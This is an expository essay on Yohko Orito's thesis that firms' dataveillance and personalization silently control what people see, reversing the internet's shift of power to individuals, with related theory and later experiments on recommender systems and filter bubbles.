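# Yohko Orito on dataveillance, silent control and the counter-control revolution

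## Orito's paper and the ideas it builds on

The counter-control revolution is a thesis about power on the internet that the Japanese scholar Yohko Orito put forward between 2009 and 2011. Orito argues that firms that continually collect data about their customers end up deciding what each customer sees, and can do so without the customers noticing. The internet had given individuals power over information, and that power thereby passes to the firms.

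Orito teaches at Ehime University in western Japan and works on business and information ethics, which asks how organisations should use information and information technology. NII's *ORITO Yoko*, an entry in the research database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists Orito as a lecturer in 2009, an associate professor from 2011 and a professor in 2026. The first three grants that Orito led were in management and business administration, which probably helps explain why the argument centres on firms. Kiyoshi Murata of Meiji University is a frequent co-author. The two published a Japanese textbook of information ethics in 2021, and much earlier, in *Japanese Risk Society*, they examined Japanese plans to use information technology to make the country safe. Orito's later work extends to digital identity, brain-machine interfaces for people with disabilities, and AI.

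Orito presented the argument three times in under two years. The first was a talk on 26 June 2009 in Greece, at a conference called Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE). Orito then published a Japanese article, *反「コントロール革命」* (2010), whose title means roughly "counter-'control revolution'". It appeared in a special issue on information ethics of 日本情報経営学会誌, a Japanese journal of information management (volume 30, number 3, pages 58–69). Most readers outside Japan will come across the English article, *The counter-control revolution* (Orito, 2011), in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* (volume 9, number 1, pages 5–19). Orito's publication list marks the English article as refereed and the Japanese one as not.

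In the Japanese article's abstract, Orito writes that control over information "seems to have shifted" to business organisations. In the English one, Orito writes that firms have "already" compromised it, but also warns of a "risk" of a counter-control revolution that "may" threaten to reverse the earlier one. Orito therefore wavers between a warning and a report of something that has happened. The method suits the warning better, because business cases can show that a firm is able to narrow what people see, but not how often firms do it or how much people lose. Orito sees a threat to intellectual freedom, the freedom to decide for oneself what information to seek, receive and pass on, and calls the unnoticed limits on it silent control.

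### The gap Orito saw

Orito developed the idea under a government research grant that ran from 2009 to 2011. In the final report on the grant, *Study of dataveillance and Online privacy protection in business organisations*, Orito (2012) explains that when the project began, scholars of information ethics, sociology and political science had mostly discussed how public agencies use personal data. Meanwhile, firms were gaining a powerful influence over society by collecting data in real time through websites, from consumers and from their own employees. The giant search engine companies were the typical case. Researchers had not yet properly weighed the convenience of this data collection against its risks, and so, in Orito's view, nobody had proposed adequate protections.

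This is a little unfair to earlier writers. The sociologist David Lyon had made much the same complaint in the 1990s. In *The Electronic Eye*, he pointed out that George Orwell never imagined that anyone but the state would be the chief watcher, whereas surveillance now had "as much to do with consumers as with citizens". Roger Clarke, the Australian privacy researcher whose vocabulary Orito uses, was also writing by 1999 about data as a basis for power over people, and he had private organisations in mind as well as public ones.

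Orito's paper seems more distinctive in asking how the data firms collect about customers affects the information those customers then receive, whereas the usual complaint is about privacy. Even a well-informed customer may not know about this effect. In a survey of young people under the same grant, Orito reports, 84% of 292 Japanese respondents and 70% of 196 Korean respondents knew that online shopping sites post a privacy policy. But a privacy policy covers what a firm collects and how it may use it, so a customer could read the whole policy and still not know which offers or search results the firm had left out.

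Orito does not oppose such systems in principle. The grant's aim was to establish their benefits as well as their risks, and the 2011 article ends with the problem of making them socially acceptable. In the grant's last year, Orito and Murata also proposed a new right for people who live with these systems, the right to forget and to be forgotten.

### Dataveillance and the profile

Dataveillance is the monitoring of people through the data they leave behind, rather than by watching them directly. Clarke coined the word in 1986 as a contraction of "data surveillance". The *Oxford English Dictionary* has since found two earlier uses, which Clarke dismisses in *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* because nobody knew of them. *Information technology and dataveillance* (Clarke, 1988) gave a full analysis, starting from the premise that data surveillance was already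 replacing conventional surveillance.

In *Introduction to Dataveillance and Information Privacy, and Definitions of Terms*, Clarke (1997) defines dataveillance as "the systematic use of personal data systems in the investigation or monitoring" of what one or more people do or communicate. A personal data system is an organisation's collection of records about people. Dataveillance was new because it was cheaper than earlier surveillance. Following someone or listening to their calls takes staff, but a computer can go through records by itself, so an organisation can afford to watch far more people.

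Clarke divides dataveillance into two kinds. Personal dataveillance concerns an identified person, generally for a specific reason, as when a tax office suspects a trader and pulls that trader's bank records. Mass dataveillance concerns groups, usually large ones, and generally aims to find individuals who belong to a class that interests the organisation. For example, an agency might compare every benefit claim with every payroll record to find people who appear in both, none of whom were under suspicion before the match. Either kind may also deter, since people who know that someone is checking may behave differently.

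Orito's dataveillance systems don't fit neatly into either category. They continually collect and use personal data, typically to give each customer a customised service. An online shop monitors all its customers, which resembles mass dataveillance, but it does so to learn about each of them and tailor what they get, rather than to find a few cheats. Clarke's definition allows for this, though his examples are mostly of organisations checking up on people.

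After collecting data and before acting on it, an organisation builds a profile, a record of what it knows or infers about a person, which it uses to predict their behaviour or judge them. Clarke describes profiling as a two-step technique. The organisation works out from past experience what a certain class of people looks like in the data, then searches its records for individuals who closely fit. Suppose a shop finds that people who buy a pram tend to buy a car seat within a few months. It can then search its sales for recent pram buyers and label each one "new parent", though the label will be wrong for some of them, such as grandparents buying a present.

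That kind of mistake is inherent in dataveillance, which, as Clarke puts it, monitors only the shadow that a person casts in data. Organisations build a model of the person from such data and then use it as a stand-in. Clarke calls this model the digital persona and warns that it is always partial and inaccurate, and that serious dangers arise when someone makes decisions based on it. Looking back in an interview, Clarke (2013) thought the original definition of dataveillance had held up well, but that the organisations with an interest in the practice had grown in number, size and market power.

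### Architecture and social sorting

A profile constrains a person only when a system uses it to determine what they can do or see. To explain this, Orito needs the idea of architecture, which treats a system's technical design as something that determines what its users can and cannot do. In the late 1990s the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig drew a person as a red dot with four forces pushing on it. Zittrain (2010) recalls in *The Fourth Quadrant* that the forces were laws, norms, the market and code, and that Lessig's insight was to see all four as forms of control. Code differs from the others because a person can break a law and take the consequences, but usually can't do something the software has no button for.

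The video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, which Nintendo released in 2001, is an everyday example. Expert players discovered moves that the designers had never intended, such as sliding across the screen by dodging diagonally into the ground. *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* (Aho, 2025) describes how the designers removed these moves from the 2008 sequel, partly to narrow the gap between experts and beginners. They didn't have to ban the moves, because players could no longer perform them. Many experts disliked the result and went back to the old game, which they could do because the old disc still ran exactly as before.

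From 2014 on, the consoles were online, and the new versions of the game sent data about play to Nintendo by default. The designers used this data to issue fourteen updates in under three years. Players mostly responded well to the updates, which made the game better balanced. But Aho argues that most people whose software updates itself in the background are unlikely to notice when an update quietly restricts their choices. The case is useful because, with low stakes and ordinary motives, it shows that an architecture can limit people without anybody meaning them harm. Orito likewise writes that the architecture of a dataveillance system determines, "intentionally or unintentionally", what information people can get.

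Social sorting means placing people in categories by their data and treating the categories differently. Direct mail did this long before the web. If two neighbours live in similar houses but only one has a record of buying by post, that one might get catalogues with special offers while the other gets none and has no reason to wonder why. Lyon saw direct mail as an attempt to channel people's behaviour, but he distinguished it from harsher kinds of control. Companies want to include the people they target, while the coercive side of surveillance falls on those who can't take much part in consumption. This complicates the picture for Orito, since a customer whom a firm sorts into a favoured category may be glad of it and is hard to call a victim. But the neighbour without the catalogues misses the special offers, and neither neighbour chose the categories.

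The English abstract of Orito's paper names only Shapiro, who is discussed in the next part. Orito probably also draws on Lessig and Lyon, but this inference rests on shared vocabulary: "architecture" in this sense usually comes from Lessig, and "social sorting" from Lyon. Lyon's work, at least, was easy to find in Japan. In *監視社会における近代的個人をめぐる構図*, an essay on the modern individual in surveillance society, the sociologist Nojiri dates general Japanese awareness of the surveillance debate to the 2002 translation of a book by Lyon. *The limit and resetting of range for Surveillance Society* (Yamaguchi, 2017) interprets Lyon's surveillance society as one in which indiscriminate monitoring automatically determines who is included and who is excluded, a reading that suits Orito's purposes.

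### Shapiro's control revolution

Orito thinks that the revolution described by Andrew Shapiro, an American lawyer and writer, is now going into reverse. In *The Control Revolution*, Shapiro (1999) described the main change as "a potentially momentous transfer of power from large institutions to individuals", which he thought the 1990s phrases "communications revolution" and "information revolution" missed. He saw individuals gaining a say over what news they took in, whom they dealt with, how they learned and worked, and how they took part in politics. Power was moving away from the politicians, officials, journalists, commercial middlemen and teachers who had been making these choices for them.

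Shapiro's best story is about Radio B92, an independent station in Belgrade. In December 1996 it was covering protests in Serbia against Slobodan Milosevic, who had annulled local elections that the opposition had won. Milosevic shut the station down on 3 December. It moved its programmes to the internet, where listeners in Serbia and abroad could hear them, and within two days the outcry had forced him to let it back on the air. The story illustrates both parts of the power Shapiro had in mind, getting information out and taking it in. Orito also considers both, asking about what people can convey as well as what they can acquire.

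Shapiro thought the new order was fragile and "could come undone at any time", partly because institutions would resist, perhaps so inconspicuously that few would notice. This idea is already close to Orito's argument. But Shapiro worried more about individuals who would use their new control badly, which the book calls oversteer. MIT Technology Review's *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999) highlighted two forms of it. People who filter their news to taste may seldom encounter views they don't share, and politicians who can poll the public instantly may stop deliberating.

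Shapiro (1999) devotes a chapter to the worry about filtering, and imagines a penniless speaker called Paine with an unpopular message. On a street corner, Paine gets at least a moment of each passer-by's attention. Online, people set their software to accept messages only from those they have approved, so Paine goes unheard even though no one has censored the message. Shapiro calls this total filtering. The magazine Reason was unimpressed. It noted that Shapiro had worried in an earlier article about companies like CompuServe controlling what people saw online, and had shifted the blame to listeners when that didn't happen. This criticism seems fair for the 1990s, but it also shows how close Orito comes to Shapiro's earlier fear, with the search engine in place of CompuServe.

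In total filtering, the listener knowingly sets the filter and could undo it, whereas in Orito's dataveillance systems the firm sets it, using a profile that the customer may never have seen. Shapiro comes closest to this in a passage on search engines, some of which had begun to auction their results, placing whoever paid most at the top. The searcher had no say in those rankings either, but they depended on the advertiser's money and hardly at all on the searcher's past.

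The phrase "control revolution" also has an older and nearly opposite meaning. James Beniger's 1986 book of the same title is about the growing capacity of organisations to control activity in an industrial economy. The legal scholar Julie Cohen still uses the phrase in much the same way in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution* (2023), to mean a leap in the capacity for fine-grained oversight and management. In this sense, the systems Orito describes continue the control revolution rather than reverse it. Orito's "counter" depends on Shapiro having been right that individuals gained the upper hand for a time, which was never obvious. Gandy (1989), writing before the web existed, already saw a "widening chasm of power" between individuals and bureaucratic organisations. Radio B92 is good evidence that some people gained a great deal from the internet, but weaker evidence that ordinary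 search engine customers did.

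## How silent control works

Orito argues that data collection leads, in several steps, to a loss of power for customers. A firm continually collects data about its customers and builds a profile of each one. The profile puts the customer in a category, and the architecture of the system determines what people in that category receive, without the customer noticing. The control over information that the internet had given to the customer has therefore passed to the firm. In the Japanese abstract, Orito explains that firms collect the data because they want to offer customised information services and can't do so without it. Both abstracts cover the argument in a few sentences, so a reader has to reconstruct some of the links from what Orito and Murata wrote elsewhere in the same years.

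### From the data to the missing books

In *Japanese Risk Society*, Murata and Orito illustrate the collection step with Suica, a prepaid rail card from the East Japan Railway Company that also works as electronic money. More than six million people were using it. Each card has its own ID number and a chip that stores data on the holder's train journeys and purchases. The company had already developed a system for tracking passengers in real time, which it said could improve customer service.

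In their 2011 conference abstract *The Right to Forget/Be Forgotten*, Murata and Orito write that firms' dataveillance systems store such data "without discarding anything" and process it automatically. One technique is collaborative filtering, which recommends to a customer what customers with similar records have liked. Another is behavioural targeting, which picks adverts based on what someone has done before. Murata and Orito call the resulting services "(pseudo-)personalised", presumably because the system fits them to a pattern that many people share. The Japanese legal scholar Yamamoto develops a similar idea in *個人主義とセグメント主義の相剋* (2017), whose title sets individualism against "segmentism". Yamamoto sees a theoretical conflict between personalisation by profiling and the principle of respect for individuals, even though personalised services seem to honour that principle.

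In an invented example of the selection step, an online bookshop stocks 10,000 books and uses each reader's profile to choose 20 to show them. Two readers, Aya and Ben, get lists with 4 titles in common, so they see 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 books between them, and 9,964 reach neither. If the shop showed everyone the same 20 books, 9,980 would reach neither. Each reader alone misses 9,980 books either way, but personalization has, if anything, put more of the stock in front of the public.

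The complaint must therefore be about who selects the books, from what data, and whether the reader knows, rather than about the number of books. If everyone sees the same list, anyone can notice that it has no poetry and complain. Aya sees only her own list, and nothing on her screen tells her that it lacks 16 of Ben's titles. Suppose she once bought gardening books for her father, and the shop now fills half her list with gardening where Ben's has politics. She would have to compare screens with Ben to find out.

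It may also get worse with time. If Aya buys one of the gardening books because they are what's on offer, the shop will take the purchase as evidence that it was right about her. This loop is a reconstruction, but it would fit Orito's interests, because the grant report for 2010 mentions the long-term effects of dataveillance systems as one of the English article's topics.

### What the firm has gained

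The last step, from unnoticed selection to a transfer of control, is the weakest, partly because "control over information" can mean two things. Murata and Orito write that people "have already lost the power to control the circulation of their personal information", which is control over data about oneself. Shapiro's revolution was mainly about control over what one reads, hears and tells others. If the shop knew everything about Aya but still showed her the same list as everybody else, she could lose the first kind of control completely and keep the second. Data about her let the shop choose for her, but she loses something as a reader only when the shop's system uses them to do so.

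Orito wavers between a "risk" of reversal and control that firms have "already" compromised, and this distinction may help reconcile the two. On a charitable reading, firms already have the power to select, and the risk lies in how they may use it. A tenant whose landlord can shut off the water is in a weak position even while the taps are running. That seems the most defensible version of the thesis, but it is weaker than the claim in Orito's English abstract that firms, "and not the individuals themselves", control what people can acquire and transmit. Taken literally, that claim is about the present and about information in general, and a reader could reasonably dispute it because people can also get information from libraries and pass it on by telephone.

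The argument also depends on how broadly intellectual freedom is defined. In *Japanese Risk Society* Murata and Orito include freedom of speech and action in it, and in the paper on forgetting they link it to memory and a person's sense of identity. A definition this broad makes it easy to find threats to intellectual freedom but hard to say when someone has lost it. The narrower definition, limited to information, gives the argument a more definite claim to prove. Aya still decides which of the 20 books to buy, but she has no say in which 20 she considers unless she already knows what else to look for.

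Orito applies the argument to what people transmit as well as what they acquire. The chain of steps supports this less well, because it explains how a profile of Aya limits what reaches Aya but doesn't directly explain any limit on what Aya can tell others. One way to extend it is to consider an author whose book is among the 9,964. The author has reached neither reader, and probably doesn't know why. The shop excluded the book because of its profiles of the readers, and it may have no profile of the author. Silent control of speakers is therefore a by-product of silent control of their audiences. It could still be serious, particularly where most speakers reach most listeners through one firm.

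People may also hold back what they say because they know someone is watching. This isn't silent control in Orito's sense, because it depends on their knowing about the surveillance.

An experiment at Facebook comes closer to covering both what people receive and what they convey. Yeung (2016) recounts in *‘Hypernudge’* that the company manipulated the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without notifying them, to test whether the emotions they encountered would change what they posted. The users' friends had written much of the material in those feeds, so Facebook was also deciding how far those friends' posts reached.

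### Hypernudges and manipulation

Because silent control can be unintentional, it differs from two better-known accounts of how firms influence people through data, both of which require intention.

Yeung, a legal scholar then at King's College London, starts from the nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A nudge predictably changes what people choose by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them or significantly changing economic incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but the hump stays the same, while Google Maps responds by using live data on the car's position and the traffic to work out a new route. Yeung calls this kind of nudge a hypernudge. The system adjusts it to the individual's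 behaviour and to trends across the population, and feeds the data back to the firm for other uses. It can also reach far more people, since a speed hump slows one or two cars at a time, whereas a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) centres on hidden influence. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Susser and colleagues contrast this with coercion, which openly removes options, whereas manipulation leaves all the options in place and steers the person's choice among them.

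Silent control doesn't fit on either side of that contrast, because it removes options without the person noticing. This idea seems to be Orito's most useful contribution to the later debate. Silent control also limits how much awareness helps. Someone who learns that an advert is playing on their loneliness can discount it, but if Aya learns that her list leaves out some books, she still doesn't know which ones.

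Each account covers cases that the others miss. Suppose nobody at the bookshop wants to keep politics from Aya, but the system has found that people with her record buy more when it shows them gardening books. Orito's account covers this. Manipulation doesn't, since nobody is trying to exploit a weakness of hers, and hypernudge covers it only if the shop's general aim of selling more books counts as the intention. Google Maps directions are a hypernudge, but they are hardly silent, since the driver knows that the app is giving them. Susser and colleagues imagine banks that aim adverts for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money. If the targets don't realise why they are seeing the adverts, this is manipulation, and it may also be a hypernudge. Orito's account barely applies, because the harm comes from what the person receives. It would apply if the bank's system also left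 out a cheaper loan for which the person qualified.

The boundary between silent control and hypernudge depends on what counts as an available option. Yeung says searchers are free in theory to review hundreds of thousands of results but in practice are likely to visit only those on the first page or two. Yeung still counts the rest as options, and so considers this a nudge. Orito would probably say that a result on page 400 has been withheld. The distinction makes little practical difference to the searcher, but it would matter to a court deciding whether the firm had denied users anything.

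Including unintended effects in silent control makes it harder to explain what is wrong with it. A manipulator's wrongdoing is fairly clear, but the fault in a system that leaves something out by accident is much less so. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021) argues that critics of data-driven influence need to know why a practice is objectionable as well as that it is, because otherwise they can't tell how much it matters or what would fix it. Orito would presumably answer that people lose intellectual freedom whether or not anyone meant them to. That is a plausible account of the harm, but it doesn't yet establish whom to blame. A firm that learns of such an effect and keeps the system running does, however, have a weaker excuse than one that never knew.

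### Four objections

One objection to the idea of silent control is that all media select. A newspaper editor leaves out most of the day's events, and a bookshop can fit only some of its books in the window. The best reply is that readers of the same newspaper can see what it printed, compare it with a rival and argue about it, while only one person sees a personal list. The editor also doesn't use a file on each reader to decide what that reader sees. This reply works, but it gives up part of the thesis. If selection itself isn't the problem, a firm that told people plainly how it selected and let them see the alternatives would avoid most of the criticism.

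A second objection is that people need help managing information. *Pixelated Person*, a work on algorithmic personalisation, describes personalisation as essential because the amount of information available is overwhelming. Orito accepts much of this. Writing shortly before Japan's data protection law came into force in 2005, Orito and Murata said that customers could enjoy timely, customised goods at lower prices, and called the use of personal data a "double-edged sword" for firms and customers alike. Still, the need for a filter doesn't settle who should set it. *Pixelated Person* also says that a few Facebook "likes" are enough to reveal correlations with someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation, and that firms use such inferences to select and deselect content. A reader might welcome help choosing among 10,000 books and still object to recommendations based on a guess about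 their religion. However, setting one's own filter takes effort, and many people may prefer to leave it to the shop.

Yeung argues that notice and consent don't satisfactorily resolve the concerns about hypernudges, and a case that Orito and Murata discuss shows one reason to doubt that consent is enough. In July 2001 the newspaper Mainichi reported that the printing company Toppan had sold a bankrupt catalogue firm's mailing list to another catalogue firm. The manager in charge insisted that the sale was legal, but the customers had hardly chosen the second firm, whatever they had agreed to with the first. In *Rethinking the Concept of Information Privacy*, Orito and Murata later argued that the 2005 law was unsuited to a society in which organisations had already collected and circulated large amounts of personal data. A customer's agreement today does little about the data that other firms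 collected years ago and still hold.

Agreeing to share one's data is not the same as agreeing to miss whatever the system later leaves out, so even perfect control over collection would not be enough to prevent silent control. A shop could ask for the second agreement, for instance by letting Aya switch to an unpersonalised list. If she tried both lists and went back to the personalised one, it would be hard to say the shop had silently controlled her.

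Orito's argument is more vulnerable to the last objection, that users can search or leave. Aya can type in any title she has heard of, and can go to another shop. She can't search for a book she doesn't know exists, though, and if she uses a search engine to find out, she is relying on what Orito considers the typical dataveillance firm. Leaving can also be hard, for instance when all one's friends are on the same social network, but this doesn't apply to bookshops. A reader with five shops to choose from, each using different data, will probably come across many of the books that any one of them leaves out. One firm's silent control becomes a counter-control revolution only if the firm is dominant, or if its rivals all select in much the same way. Orito doesn't argue for either condition in the abstracts, though the emphasis on giant search engines suggests that Orito had the first in mind.

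### Orito's remedies

Orito wants dataveillance systems that society can accept, rather than an end to them. In the final grant report, Orito says that privacy measures will work only if they suit a country's culture and economy and keep up with the technology. Orito and Murata worried in particular that companies in Japan, where they thought people attached less importance to the right to privacy, would obey the new law and do nothing more. This worry also applies to silent control, because a shop can obey a privacy law without telling Aya how it chooses books for her. If the analysis is right, an acceptable system would at least tell people that it is selecting for them and on what basis, and show them what they would get without the selection. These requirements are an inference from the argument, not Orito's proposal.

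The more original remedy is the right to forget and be forgotten, which Murata and Orito proposed in 2011. They argue that markets and architecture now work against forgetting and that existing social norms don't stop them, so society may need a new norm or a legal right. In the same work they credit Lessig with the four forces that regulate behaviour, which makes it more likely that Orito's "architecture" comes from him.

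Murata and Orito define the two halves of the right separately. The right to forget is a person's right not to be forced to recall something they would otherwise never have recalled. A couple who bought a pram and then lost the baby might invoke it against a shop that keeps sending them offers on car seats. The right to be forgotten is a person's right to be free from any use of information about them that harms them. Both definitions are provisional. Murata and Orito say the right can't be absolute, because it would sometimes conflict with free speech and the public's right to know.

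The European right of the same name works differently. De Terwangne (2012), in *Internet Privacy and the Right to Be Forgotten/Right to Oblivion*, defines it as a right to have information about oneself deleted after a certain time. After the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove links in a well-known case, Google set up an online request form. According to figures Floridi cites, Google had received 282,407 requests and evaluated more than a million web addresses by 12 July 2015. So people do use such a right when they have one, but they have to know what they want removed. Murata and Orito assume that individuals can't control the circulation of their data at all, so their version of the right is aimed at harmful uses, whoever holds the data.

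This makes it a better fit for silent control than deletion on request, since a firm could violate it even if the victim never found the file. But it would also be hard to enforce, because Aya can't complain about a harm she hasn't noticed. A regulator or researcher would have to look for it for her, and someone would have to decide when a missing book counts as harm.

The right to forget is an odder response to silent control, because silent control keeps information from people and this right would keep more from them. To respect it, a shop might need to work out what a customer would rather not remember, which means more profiling. The right has its own merits, and Basu (2022) has since argued in *The Importance of Forgetting* that we can have a moral duty to forget some things about other people. But it protects peace of mind better than it protects the freedom to find things out. If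 a shop wiped Aya's profile, it would stop sending her unwelcome reminders but would show her the same 20 books as everyone else.

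## Automated personalization and what users notice

Aya's bookshop is an invented example with the two features that silent control needs: personalization narrows what she sees, and she doesn't notice. Orito's business cases couldn't show whether real services have these features, but since then firms and academics have run experiments on millions of people.

### How a recommender system can narrow a feed

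A recommender system is software that picks items for each user. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the one used by a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app or swipes for more, the system first cuts billions of videos down to several million candidates. It then predicts how the person would respond to each one, including how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. The predictions draw on the time of day, the person's location and their embedding, a long list of numbers representing the tastes the system has inferred from their past behaviour. The system combines the predictions into one score per video, ranks the videos and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone. Which videos the person watches or swipes past becomes data for later predictions.

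An embedding is a kind of profile, but the ranking also depends on how much weight the company gives each predicted response. In an invented example, the system predicts that Ben will watch a cookery clip for 0.9 minutes, with a 5% chance of liking it, and a news clip for 0.6 minutes, with a 20% chance of liking it. If a minute of watching and a like each earn one point, the cookery clip ranks higher, by 0.95 to 0.80. If the company triples the value of a like, the news clip ranks higher, by 1.20 to 1.05. Ben's data are the same in both cases, and his screen doesn't show that the company has changed the formula.

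Such a system can narrow a feed without anyone intending it. Suppose it underestimates how much Ben likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows him any, so he has few chances to watch one, and the estimate stays low. Luo and colleagues call this feedback "self-censoring". They add that a company may update its system only when new data differ enough from the old, in which case a few stray signals from Ben won't change anything.

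Luo and colleagues studied the loop through a campaign the app ran to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late. Between 29 April and 6 May 2022, the app added a small bonus to these videos' scores from 1 to 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and removed the bonus for each user once one reminder had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% that week and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the bonus ended.

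Their explanation is that the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content. The reminders revealed the demand, and the system then recommended more similar videos. This is an inference, since the experiment randomised the bonus and not the later updating, but it fits the shift in people's feeds towards related videos. If it is right, these users had been missing a category of video they would have enjoyed, and neither they nor the company knew. That would be close to a pure case of unintentional silent control. It would also count against the idea that control has passed to the firm, because this firm wanted people to sleep but ended up keeping them awake.

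### Experiments on narrowing

The most direct test of personalization is to switch it off, as Kalra (2025) did in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* with an Indian app similar to TikTok that had about 200 million users. The app showed two million of them randomly chosen posts instead of the personalized feed, while six million others kept the usual feed. People with the random feed saw fewer posts of the kinds they were used to, so personalization had been narrowing what they saw.

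Kalra looked most closely at abusive political posts, mainly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Among users who had previously seen the most of these posts, those who kept the usual feed saw 38 in a month, and those given the random feed saw 49% fewer. The random feed also reduced the total number of posts they viewed by 23%, but the share that were abusive still fell by roughly a third. Users who had previously seen the fewest abusive posts saw more with the random feed, about 13 instead of 10, so the narrower feed had given them some protection. The random feed was also unpopular. Time on the app fell by 35%, and the users most drawn to abusive posts reported spending more time on other apps.

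An older Spotify experiment matches the bookshop example surprisingly well. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, compared users who received personalized podcast recommendations with users who received unpersonalized ones. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%. It reduced the variety of what the average individual listened to by 11.51%, but increased the variety across all listeners by 5.96%. Like Aya and Ben, the listeners had less in common but together covered more of what was available. The effect also spread to parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, so people may carry a narrowed taste into what they choose for themselves.

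The best recent evidence against narrowing comes from Netflix. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some kept the recommender system as it stood at the start, while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased the number of different titles each person played by 1.2% and made viewing less concentrated on hits. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each title's share of all plays and adds the squares, so a lower index means less concentration. The index fell by 1.2% for plays and by 5.7% for recommendations.

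Moderately popular titles benefited. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, apparently because so few people watch these titles that the system has little data on who would like them. Better personalization may therefore do little for the most obscure work, which matters for the author whose book reached neither Aya nor Ben.

All the researchers worked for Netflix, though the experiment's size and design make the result hard to dismiss. The larger limitation is that it compares newer personalization with older personalization, rather than with no personalization. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer to that comparison by using a model of Netflix viewers to estimate the effects of other systems. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and barely improve variety, while recommending whatever is most popular would cut viewing by 12% and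 make variety much worse. These are estimates from a model, whereas Kalra's app actually replaced the feed, but they suggest that an unpersonalised list isn't necessarily a broad one.

Some research uses simulated users, which can watch for as long as the researcher likes. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes two that started with new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili. After 800 interactions, the variety of categories in their feeds had fallen by 20% and 40%. But a new account has no history, so its feed probably has to start broad, and almost any personalization would narrow it somewhat. Two simulated users also can't show how large the decline is for most people.

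On balance, personalization seems able to narrow what a person sees, at least on feeds that people scroll through for hours, but it doesn't always do so, and better systems may do it less. The size of the effect depends a lot on what personalization is compared with. The right comparison for Orito's argument is what people would find if they chose for themselves, and a random feed or a list of hits is a poor substitute for that.

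### The filter bubble and changes of opinion

In 2011, the year of Orito's English article, the American activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, which made a similar worry famous. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises Pariser's filter bubble as a state of intellectual isolation, in which a system guesses what someone would like to see and surrounds them with views they already hold. Orito's idea is broader, since silent control could hide a cheap loan or a gardening book as easily as an opposing opinion. It also concerns who sets the limits on what people see, and a filter bubble is one possible result of those limits.

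Researchers disagree about Pariser's idea of the filter bubble. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says the idea has held up well empirically, and cites work showing that recommendations become less varied over time. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* cites a study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a bubble. Both can be right, because a feed may become less varied without becoming politically one-sided. Even a one-sided feed may not change people's opinions.

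Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that last step in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using four experiments on a total of 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people used a copy of YouTube to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the four were evenly split. The slanted offers made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal than the balanced offers did, and conservatives' choices 12 points less liberal.

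Opinions barely moved, and the few detectable shifts were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed some people a series of increasingly extreme videos to test whether recommendations lead users down a "rabbit hole", and again found little change. Sessions in the YouTube experiments averaged only 23 minutes, so the results can't rule out effects that build up over years. But a month of random posts in Kalra's study didn't detectably change political attitudes either.

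A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other side didn't change.

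X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in general and pushed down posts from traditional media, rather than reflecting each user's views, so this isn't really a filter bubble. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* further complicates the idea of a bubble by finding that X amplifies posts that clash with many users' own values, especially Democrats'. A possible reason, which the paper leaves for future work to test, is that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

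Both findings about X fit Orito's argument better than Pariser's. A feed that leaves out news reports, or fills up with things the reader dislikes, limits what the reader receives without confirming anyone's opinions. Orito's argument also doesn't require opinions to change, since someone who misses half the news and votes as before has still lost some control over what they know.

### What people know about the selection

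Most of Orito's own evidence on awareness is about privacy. In the 2011 survey, most of the young Japanese and Korean respondents knew that shopping sites post privacy policies. When asked whether a policy was important to their online shopping, 187 of 252 in Japan (74.2%) and 118 of 131 in Korea (90.1%) said it was. The Koreans were less likely to know about the policies but seem to have valued them more, though the 90.1% leaves out a third of the Korean sample and may be too high. Neither question measures whether respondents were aware of selection.

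For *I Will Continue to Use This Nonetheless*, Orito, Fukuta and Murata (2014) surveyed 368 students at Meiji and Ehime universities in November 2013 about social media. Of those who answered, 95% said that protecting their privacy on social media was important, yet over 70% of Facebook users and over 70% of Twitter users had not read the site's terms or privacy policy. A third (33.0%) expected companies to reuse the personal data in their posts, but 95.7% thought this hadn't happened to anything they had posted.

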